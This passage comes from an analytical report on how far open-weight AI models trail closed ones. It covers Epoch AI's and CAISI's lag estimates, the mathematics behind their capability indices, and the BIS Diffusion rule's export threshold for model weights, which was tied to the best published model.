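Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, was more interested in whether the lag was growing or shrinking. If it was growing, she told Time, regulators could worry less about open models, because any new danger would appear first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If it was shrinking, governments would have to think much harder about whether and when to regulate open development, which has no central body to regulate.

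Seger's argument is sound but limited, because nobody could tell from "about one year" whether the lag was stable or shrinking. A stable lag of 12 months and a lag that falls from 20 months to 4 can have the same average. The length of the lag also matters. A nine-month review like the NTIA's would leave officials three months to act if the lag were 12 months, but would end three months too late if it were 6 months, as on GPQA Diamond.

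Some people welcome a short lag. The week the estimate came out, Meta made Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It argued that American leadership in open-source AI was good for the economy and crucial to global security. On that view, the government should want the best American open models to be as close to the frontier as possible. The estimate supports neither side, because it measures only the length of the lag, not whether a downloadable model at that level does more harm than good.

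To settle that, Seger wanted governments to specify the harm they feared and how openness would lead to it, and then look for the best point to intervene. This would also change how one measures the lag. Neither MMLU nor GPQA Diamond tests whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen, although a model that does well on them has some of the relevant knowledge. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face pointed out in the same article that people can adapt open models to particular tasks, and that the adapted models sometimes beat closed ones. The delay for a specialised misuse could therefore be much shorter than a year, even if the average on general tests were right.

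## January 2025: an export rule tied to the best open-weight model

Two months after Epoch AI published its one-year estimate, the US government wrote a comparison between open and closed models into its export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the Diffusion rule, as it is usually called, concerned advanced chips. It also included what the law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, calls the first export controls on model weights.

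Exporting a closed model's weights would have required a licence until open-weight models caught up with it by the rule's own measure. The lag would therefore have determined how long each control lasted, although the controls did not depend on any estimate of the lag in months.

### Which weights needed a licence

The rule created a new Export Control Classification Number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That threshold was about 2.6 times the figure Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse unless the destination was one of 18 listed allies and partners. An exception let companies based in the United States or those 18 places keep the weights in secure facilities almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule added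 no restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface.

BIS concentrated on weights because a rival who obtained only a model's architecture and code would still need thousands of advanced chips to train it. After a single theft of the weights, anyone could copy them, remove the safeguards and use the model without training it.

BIS chose 10²⁶ operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and noted that developers fix a compute budget before training starts. That makes compute a convenient measure for a regulator, because a company can tell in advance whether its model will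 need a licence.

The threshold may have been too high to cover the models BIS had in mind. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, one of the leading closed models of 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, in which case it would have needed no licence.

However, the rule's counting method could give a higher total. It began with the formula Epoch AI uses, then added compute for some machine-generated data. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it.

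Suppose a company trains a closed model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, largely on unpublished text generated by another closed model that took 8 × 10²⁵ to train. Neither figure reaches 10²⁶, but the total for the new model is at least 1.4 × 10²⁶, so it needs a licence. Without this provision, the other model's compute would not count. The provision works best when a company distils its own models, because a company that distils a competitor's may not know how much compute the competitor used.

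### How the threshold moved

A note to ECCN 4E091 released some closed models from control as published ones improved. Officials or exporters would have had to work through three steps:

1. Identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
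3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The threshold equals the number of operations used to train the best open-weight model only if that model's developer used the most efficient published methods.

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it becomes the most advanced published model. If no published method can match it with fewer operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁶, and closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but fewer than 2 × 10²⁶ no longer need a licence. If published methods could match it with 1.2 × 10²⁶, fewer closed models stop needing one. If 8 × 10²⁵ would be enough, none do, because closed models below that level never needed a licence.

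| Closed model's training compute | Threshold 2 × 10²⁶ | Threshold 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Threshold 8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt | Controlled |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled | Controlled |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

The threshold could also be higher than the open model's own compute, because a developer can publish weights and keep its training methods secret. If everyone else would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the model, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ becomes exempt too.

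Once the threshold had risen, more efficient training methods could not lower it. Suppose it stood at 2 × 10²⁶ and researchers then published a technique that halved the compute needed for training. Without this provision, models that were no longer controlled would come under control again, perhaps after their owners had sent the weights abroad. BIS wanted exporters to have certainty. The provision also makes sense because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

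Exporters could classify their own models if BIS had published guidance, or if the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had issued a technical opinion. Otherwise they could ask BIS to decide. The government would therefore have had to compare open and closed models regularly, as the NTIA had recommended six months earlier. The rule did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them.

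### Closed models built on open ones

A separate test covered closed models that a company made by further training an open-weight model. Such a model was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. The introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but this is probably a mistake, because the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is exactly 25% of 10²⁶.

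ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, describes the 25% as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The regulation defines it as a share of the threshold, which can give a different limit. If the open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train but published methods could match it with 1.2 × 10²⁶, the firm's version would allow 5 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training and the regulation only 3 × 10²⁵.

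When the threshold is 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit is 5 × 10²⁵. A company that adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations to the open model in the example can freely export the resulting closed model, which has a total of 2.4 × 10²⁶. If it adds 6 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence.

In January 2025 this test would have made no difference to a company building on Llama 3.1 405B. The company would have had to add 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach 10²⁶, well over the exemption's limit. The test could help only companies that started from an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS wanted to reassure people who adapt open models that a relatively small amount of extra training would not bring their models under the control.

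### Why BIS exempted open weights

Part of the reason was legal, since US export regulations generally do not cover published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the exemption as consistent with its general practice. Even the security guidelines for foreign data centres, reproduced in the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), have a clause protecting the intentional publication of weights, data and code.

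BIS also argued from the state of the technology, saying it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers had private methods for getting more out of the same compute. It did not say how long the lag was.

BIS thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation software, that the large AI developers lacked the expertise to make. Outsiders could also examine the models for dangers.

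This is a good case for not restricting the open models of January 2025, but a weaker one for the exemption as written, which covered any published model, however powerful. BIS cited the NTIA's report and promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the NTIA had gone further and proposed thresholds at which officials would consider restrictions. Under the Diffusion rule, a stronger open model automatically relaxed the controls on closed models, while restricting open models would have required a new rule.

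### Compute stood in for capability

BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model because nobody would have a reason to steal them when a better one was free to download. But the rule used benchmarks only to identify the best open-weight model. It then judged each closed model by its training compute, so it could exempt a model that was stronger than the best open-weight one or restrict a model that was weaker.

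Under the threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ would be exempt even if private methods had made it much better than any published model. BIS's reason for the exemption would not apply to such a model, because it would still be worth stealing. BIS almost certainly saw this as a real possibility, since it had cited closed developers' private methods as a reason for their lead.

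The opposite error could keep a closed model under export control long after open models had overtaken it. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, took only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If published methods could reproduce it with that much compute, it would imply a threshold about 17 times too low to free any closed model from the control. Open developers could catch up with every closed model without freeing any of them, and their progress would raise the threshold less as their published methods became more efficient.

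Comparing the closed model's benchmark scores with those of the best published model would fit BIS's reasoning better, but it would give exporters an incentive to make their models score badly, since a low score would remove the need for a licence. Compute is harder to disguise, though under the rule inflated scores for open models could still raise the threshold for everyone.

### Foreign releases

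The most advanced open-weight model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could loosen an American control by publishing the weights of a better model. BIS accepted this because it expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad and thought that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

The argument is sound if the foreign model is as capable, because keeping the American weights secret would no longer deny anyone much. But models with the same average score can differ greatly on a particular task, so a published model might match a closed one across many benchmarks and still be much worse at cyberattacks. The rule would then stop controlling the closed weights even though they would still give an attacker new capabilities.

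Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over the weights of closed models trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips covered by US export law. A foreign company could therefore need a US licence to send its weights to one customer but not to publish them for everyone. This follows from the general exemption for published information, but it is awkward for a rule meant to stop dangerous weights from spreading. It also gave developers a small incentive to publish.

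### Objections and withdrawal

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the government for setting out to control AI weights and then exempting most of them. That description is fair, although BIS meant to leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The essay also argues that constitutional protection for code as speech is an obstacle to restricting publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. BIS avoided the question by exempting published weights.

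Other opponents wanted fewer controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was among the companies that opposed the rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS had asked for comments by 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Its docket lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

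The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not discuss the moving threshold. No one had had a chance to see the threshold work, because when BIS wrote the rule it knew of no open model large enough to move it.

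BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The rule's text remained in the regulations because the rule had legally taken effect on 13 January, as GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms. Pillsbury, a law firm, says companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission was itself a rule.

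On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review, then withdrew it on 13 March. The government had earlier described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion rule's changes and introduce a more streamlined system, as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That wording left open whether the controls on weights would remain.

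BIS issued another rule in November 2026. It restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added controls on data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule about access to chips and servers, and does not mention model weights or a threshold tied to published models. BIS does not appear to have used the moving threshold again.

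## 2025: DeepSeek R1 and estimates of three months

BIS wrote in the Diffusion rule that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Five days after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released the weights of R1, a model it described as "on par with OpenAI-o1". OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, and allowed people to train other models on its outputs.

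### What R1 matched

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. Most of the scores below come from VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. The LiveCodeBench scores come from *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
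| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (regularly updated coding problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 90.8% | 91.8% |

R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. Most of the differences are tiny. AIME has 30 questions a year, so R1's lead on it is less than one question.

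R1 came out 34 days after that version of o1, so it lagged on these tests by about one month. But OpenAI had released a weaker preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, a little over four months before R1. The public therefore waited about one month for a downloadable model with o1's scores and about four months for a strong downloadable model of the same kind.

R1 changed expectations partly because of who made it and how little compute it took to train. In 2024, people forecasting the lag had worried about the cost of training and whether Meta would keep paying for it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also published its training method, while the leading American companies were disclosing less about theirs. Epoch AI later described DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI "at least on some benchmarks", despite using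 a fraction of the compute. The news shook the stock market and started a dispute about US chip controls.

R1 looked weaker on tests that DeepSeek did not run. DeepSeek had reported that R1 beat o1 on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, later ran the benchmark on R1 with its own setup. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, R1 solved 25.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 42.6%. CAISI did not test o1, so its result does not show whether R1 or o1 was better.

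Cloutier and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to believe of such a popular model, but their complaint is about usefulness, which mathematics scores don't measure.

### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

The measured lag can depend greatly on the choice of test, as it did for R1. Epoch AI designed the ECI to avoid relying on one test. The index also allows comparisons over several years, during which any single test is likely to become too easy. However, developers and testers run each model on only some benchmarks, which complicates these comparisons.

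Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. It is similar to item response theory (IRT), which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. In Epoch AI's current version, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

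| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (machine-learning code) | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

Two models 10 ECI points apart should therefore differ by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The weaker model would seem much further behind if judged only by ARC-AGI.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model X was tested only on an easy benchmark and model Y only on a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model Z was tested on both, scoring 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula places Z 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder, and since X and Y both scored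 50%, Y is 20 points more capable than X.

The real calculation does this for every model and benchmark at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores. They did not use release dates or training compute, so they did not assume that newer or larger models are better. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

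The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points is therefore half the difference between those two models, and the number alone doesn't indicate what a model can do.

The main weakness of the ECI is that it represents every ability with one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. An open-weight model that is strong in mathematics and weak in software engineering could have the same ECI as a closed model with the opposite strengths. The index also uses test scores as they are, so it doesn't remove the effect of training for public tests.

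### Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate

On 30 October 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones since 2023. The lag averaged 3.5 months across the scores that both kinds of model had reached (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). In its headline, Epoch AI put the lag at around three months.

Epoch AI averaged the score gap across dates rather than across scores and found a gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. That is similar to the difference in score between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart.

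The average gap of 7 ECI points suggests a longer lag than the estimated average. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the 20 ECI points between them correspond to about 0.84 units. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. At that rate, a 7-point gap takes a little over six months to close, nearly twice the estimated lag. The conversion is rough and both averages have wide intervals, but part of the difference comes from the method.

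The average lag includes only scores that open-weight models had reached. In October 2025, the best open-weight model in the index was DeepSeek's May update of R1, at 139.6. OpenAI's o3 had reached 144.2 in April, and GPT-5 had reached 150 in August. When Epoch AI published, no open-weight model in the index had matched o3's score in the six and a half months since it was set, but the 3.5-month average did not include that wait. The scores of o3 and GPT-5 did count towards the score gap on every date after their release.

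Epoch AI cautioned that the gap then probably looked larger than it was, because Epoch did not yet have enough results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI had said that this model was at "near-parity" with its closed o4-mini on core reasoning tests. o4-mini scores 143.4 on the index. If gpt-oss-120b had matched that score across the whole index, open-weight models would have caught up with o4-mini in under four months.

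### Why the average fell from a year

Epoch AI's 2024 and 2025 estimates both include the long wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up on the ECI, yet the average lag from 2023 onwards is only 3.5 months. Faster open-weight developers are only one of several reasons for the short average.

The 2024 report went back to 2018, while the ECI left out models from before 2023 because they had too few results. The "one year" figure was also the middle of a wide range, and the 2025 average is much closer to the bottom of that range, which was six months on GPQA Diamond.

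Another reason is that the October estimate gives every ECI point the same weight, however long closed models took to gain it. The best closed score rose by only about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by more than 10 points in the six months to the December 2024 version of o1. The 14-month wait applies only to the scores that GPT-4 reached first. Open-weight models matched most of the next 14 points much faster, and those points make up a large part of the average.

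The later lags were short. DeepSeek-V3 was released on 26 December 2024 and scored 132.3 points. By the simple formula, it was about three and a half months behind o1-mini. The May 2025 update of R1 was just over five months behind o1.

Counting statistical ties as catching up shortened the average lag further. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, which counted as a tie, so the lag was zero from Llama's release until OpenAI released o1-mini 51 days later.

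Open-weight developers probably did get faster at catching up, since DeepSeek came within about five months of several OpenAI models and no open-weight developer had done that with GPT-4. But the fall in the estimated gap from 12 months to 3.5 exaggerates the improvement. Epoch AI reported that the gap varied considerably and sometimes closed completely, and its next estimate, in May 2026, was slightly longer.

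### Longer lags in coding and cyber tests

On WeirdML, open-weight models were much further behind. Each model gets five attempts to write working code for each of 19 machine-learning tasks, usually over five separate runs, and its score is the average of its best results. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor its May update caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all from other Chinese developers, roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models had still not matched the advance OpenAI made with o1.

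Eleven months is a minimum, because no open-weight model had caught up yet. The post also acknowledges that the estimate is based on very little data. WeirdML is only one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so a model can be within a point of o1 on the index and still be well behind it on the kind of coding WeirdML tests.

The US government found a similar pattern in September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not estimate how many months DeepSeek trailed.

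In December, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside those for the earlier models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on some of CAISI's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
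| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, three months after GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark SMT 2025. But on SWE-bench Verified it was 10 points below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier. Someone could therefore cite the model as evidence either that open-weight developers had caught up with the best closed models or that they were at least half a year behind.

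Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said of the September results that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That is fair for Cybench, on which GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points, but its lead on MMLU-Pro was less than one point. The comparison was also between countries, and one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. V3.1 beat it on four of the six benchmarks in the table. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* notes that CAISI did not test DeepSeek's newer V3.2, but DeepSeek had released an experimental version of it only the day before CAISI's report.

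### The UK estimate of four to eight months

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months. AISI measured how long an open model took to score at least as high as each leading closed model. The four-month figure came from eight benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's index, covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and use of several languages.

The eight-month figure came from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it, and METR finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks include software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AISI described eight months as an upper bound.

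AISI suggested two explanations for the difference. Developers that trail the leaders may train more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long, multi-step tasks. If the first explanation is right, the four-month figure is too short even for the abilities the index is supposed to measure. If the second is right, both figures could be correct, and a government should use the longer one for tasks such as sustained hacking. In later tests, AISI found that open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, which supports a longer lag in that area.

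AISI also found that the lag shrank for a year and a half until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. After that, the size of the lag depended on the test. Predicting from R1 that open-weight models would soon catch up meant extending a trend that had probably ended, at least on longer tasks.

### The Stanford AI Index's leaderboard gap

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gave another widely quoted figure, which measured the gap in ratings rather than in time. It reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had fallen from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

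The scale works much like chess ratings, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the open-weight model were rated 1,300, a 1.7% lead would be 22 points, and voters would prefer the closed model about 53% of the time. An 8% lead would be 104 points, and voters would prefer the closed model about 65% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage leads, even though the votes would be the same.

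The fall still means that voters had become less likely to prefer the closed model. But it doesn't measure how long open-weight developers took to catch up. Calculating that would require the date when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's rating. People voting on short answers may also miss weaknesses that appear in long software tasks.

### Models for home computers

A large open-weight model is free to download but expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B and R1 each need several data-centre chips, which anyone who wants to run them privately has to buy or rent. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI models within a year.

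Unlike the ordinary lag, this one counts the time until a capability fits on cheap hardware as well as the time until the weights are public. It is relevant to misuse by individuals, who could run a model on such hardware at home without a cloud company noticing. The ordinary lag is more relevant to large organisations, which can afford the bigger models.

Distillation is one way to make these small models. With R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and said that the versions with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters performed on par with o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The lag may have been longer on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose, but for some kinds of reasoning it was already unsafe to assume a lag of a year.

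### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration backed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

The plan, copied in AGORA's online collection of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several reasons for supporting open-weight models. Start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed developer. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Researchers need access to weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also thought open models could become global standards in business and research, and wanted those standards to be American.

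Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets this as a response to the spread of Chinese models. Qwen and DeepSeek were already widely used in research and industry, inside and outside China, and they appealed to countries that wanted more control over their technology than a contract with an American company would give.

The plan left the decision to publish weights with developers. To help them and their users, it proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power through a financial market for compute and a national research programme. It also told the NTIA to bring companies together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, the NTIA had recommended monitoring these models and preparing to restrict them if necessary.

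In the plan's proposals on open models, the administration did not cite any estimate of the lag. Epoch AI had not yet produced its three-month estimate, and the best-known estimate was still about one year. Neither figure would have changed most of the argument. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records to OpenAI benefits from a good downloadable model whether that model is three months or a year behind closed ones.

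The argument about global standards depends instead on how American open-weight models compare with Chinese ones. On the ECI as published that October, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 and DeepSeek's May update of R1 scored 139.6. The administration had good reason to worry that the leading open models were Chinese. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two weeks after the plan, but in CAISI's results it was not clearly ahead of DeepSeek V3.1.

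The idea of a lag does appear in the plan's section on national security. The administration wrote that risks in the best American models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". It told CAISI to test leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to evaluate Chinese models. This resembles the first step of the NTIA's 2024 procedure, in which tests of closed models give warning of what will later be downloadable. But the administration did not estimate how far ahead the warning would come, or set a level of danger at which it would reconsider its support for publishing weights.

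## May 2026: eight months or four

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new open-weight model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. On 29 May, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. The two groups roughly agreed about how good the best open-weight models were, and differed more over how many months behind that put them. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch AI rated another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, only slightly above GPT-5.

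### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights on 24 April. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and tested it on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, the exam-board method that the ECI resembles. It chose the simplest version, in which tasks differ only in difficulty:

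p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve used in the ECI. The model's chance is 50% when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

As with the ECI, the calculation finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known results. But the ECI uses average scores on whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark its own slope, while CAISI's version uses single tasks and gives them all the same slope. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. However, the formula can't identify bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, strong models fail the question as often as weak ones do, and the formula gives it a high difficulty.

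CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Otherwise a benchmark with hundreds of tasks could far outweigh one with a few dozen.

The eight-month estimate comes from a chart of 35 models and 16 benchmarks, which uses more data than the V4 comparison. CAISI fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, and the American line tends to be roughly eight months ahead. V4 Pro's result is consistent with this, since GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before it. CAISI published error ranges for the models' capabilities but not for the lag.

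### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports capability on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points.

The formula gives the gap an exact meaning in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

The ratio of two models' odds of solving a task is the same for every task, because the task's difficulty cancels out. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. CAISI's own rule of thumb gives about 12.5 because it rounds the increase in odds for every 200 points to threefold.

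The effect of 14 times lower odds on V4 Pro's success rate depends on how hard the task is for GPT-5.5, so V4 Pro does not solve just a fourteenth as many tasks. These three invented tasks show how the effect varies.

| Task | GPT-5.5's chance | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 87.5% |
| Medium | 90% | 38.9% |
| Hard | 50% | 6.6% |
| Average | 79.7% | 44.3% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of these tasks would give scores of about 80% and 44%. CAISI found similar scores on PortBench, its own test of whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

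Other tests showed almost no gap. On PUMaC 2024, a set of problems from a high-school mathematics competition, both models scored 96%. If the problems were all equally hard and the 460-point gap applied to them, GPT-5.5 should have scored 99.7%. But with scores this close to the maximum, a few slips or faulty questions can hide a large difference, so PUMaC can't show whether GPT-5.5 is much better at mathematics.

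### Three tests account for most of the gap

The table gives the results for V4 Pro and the two strongest American models in the comparison.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
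| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

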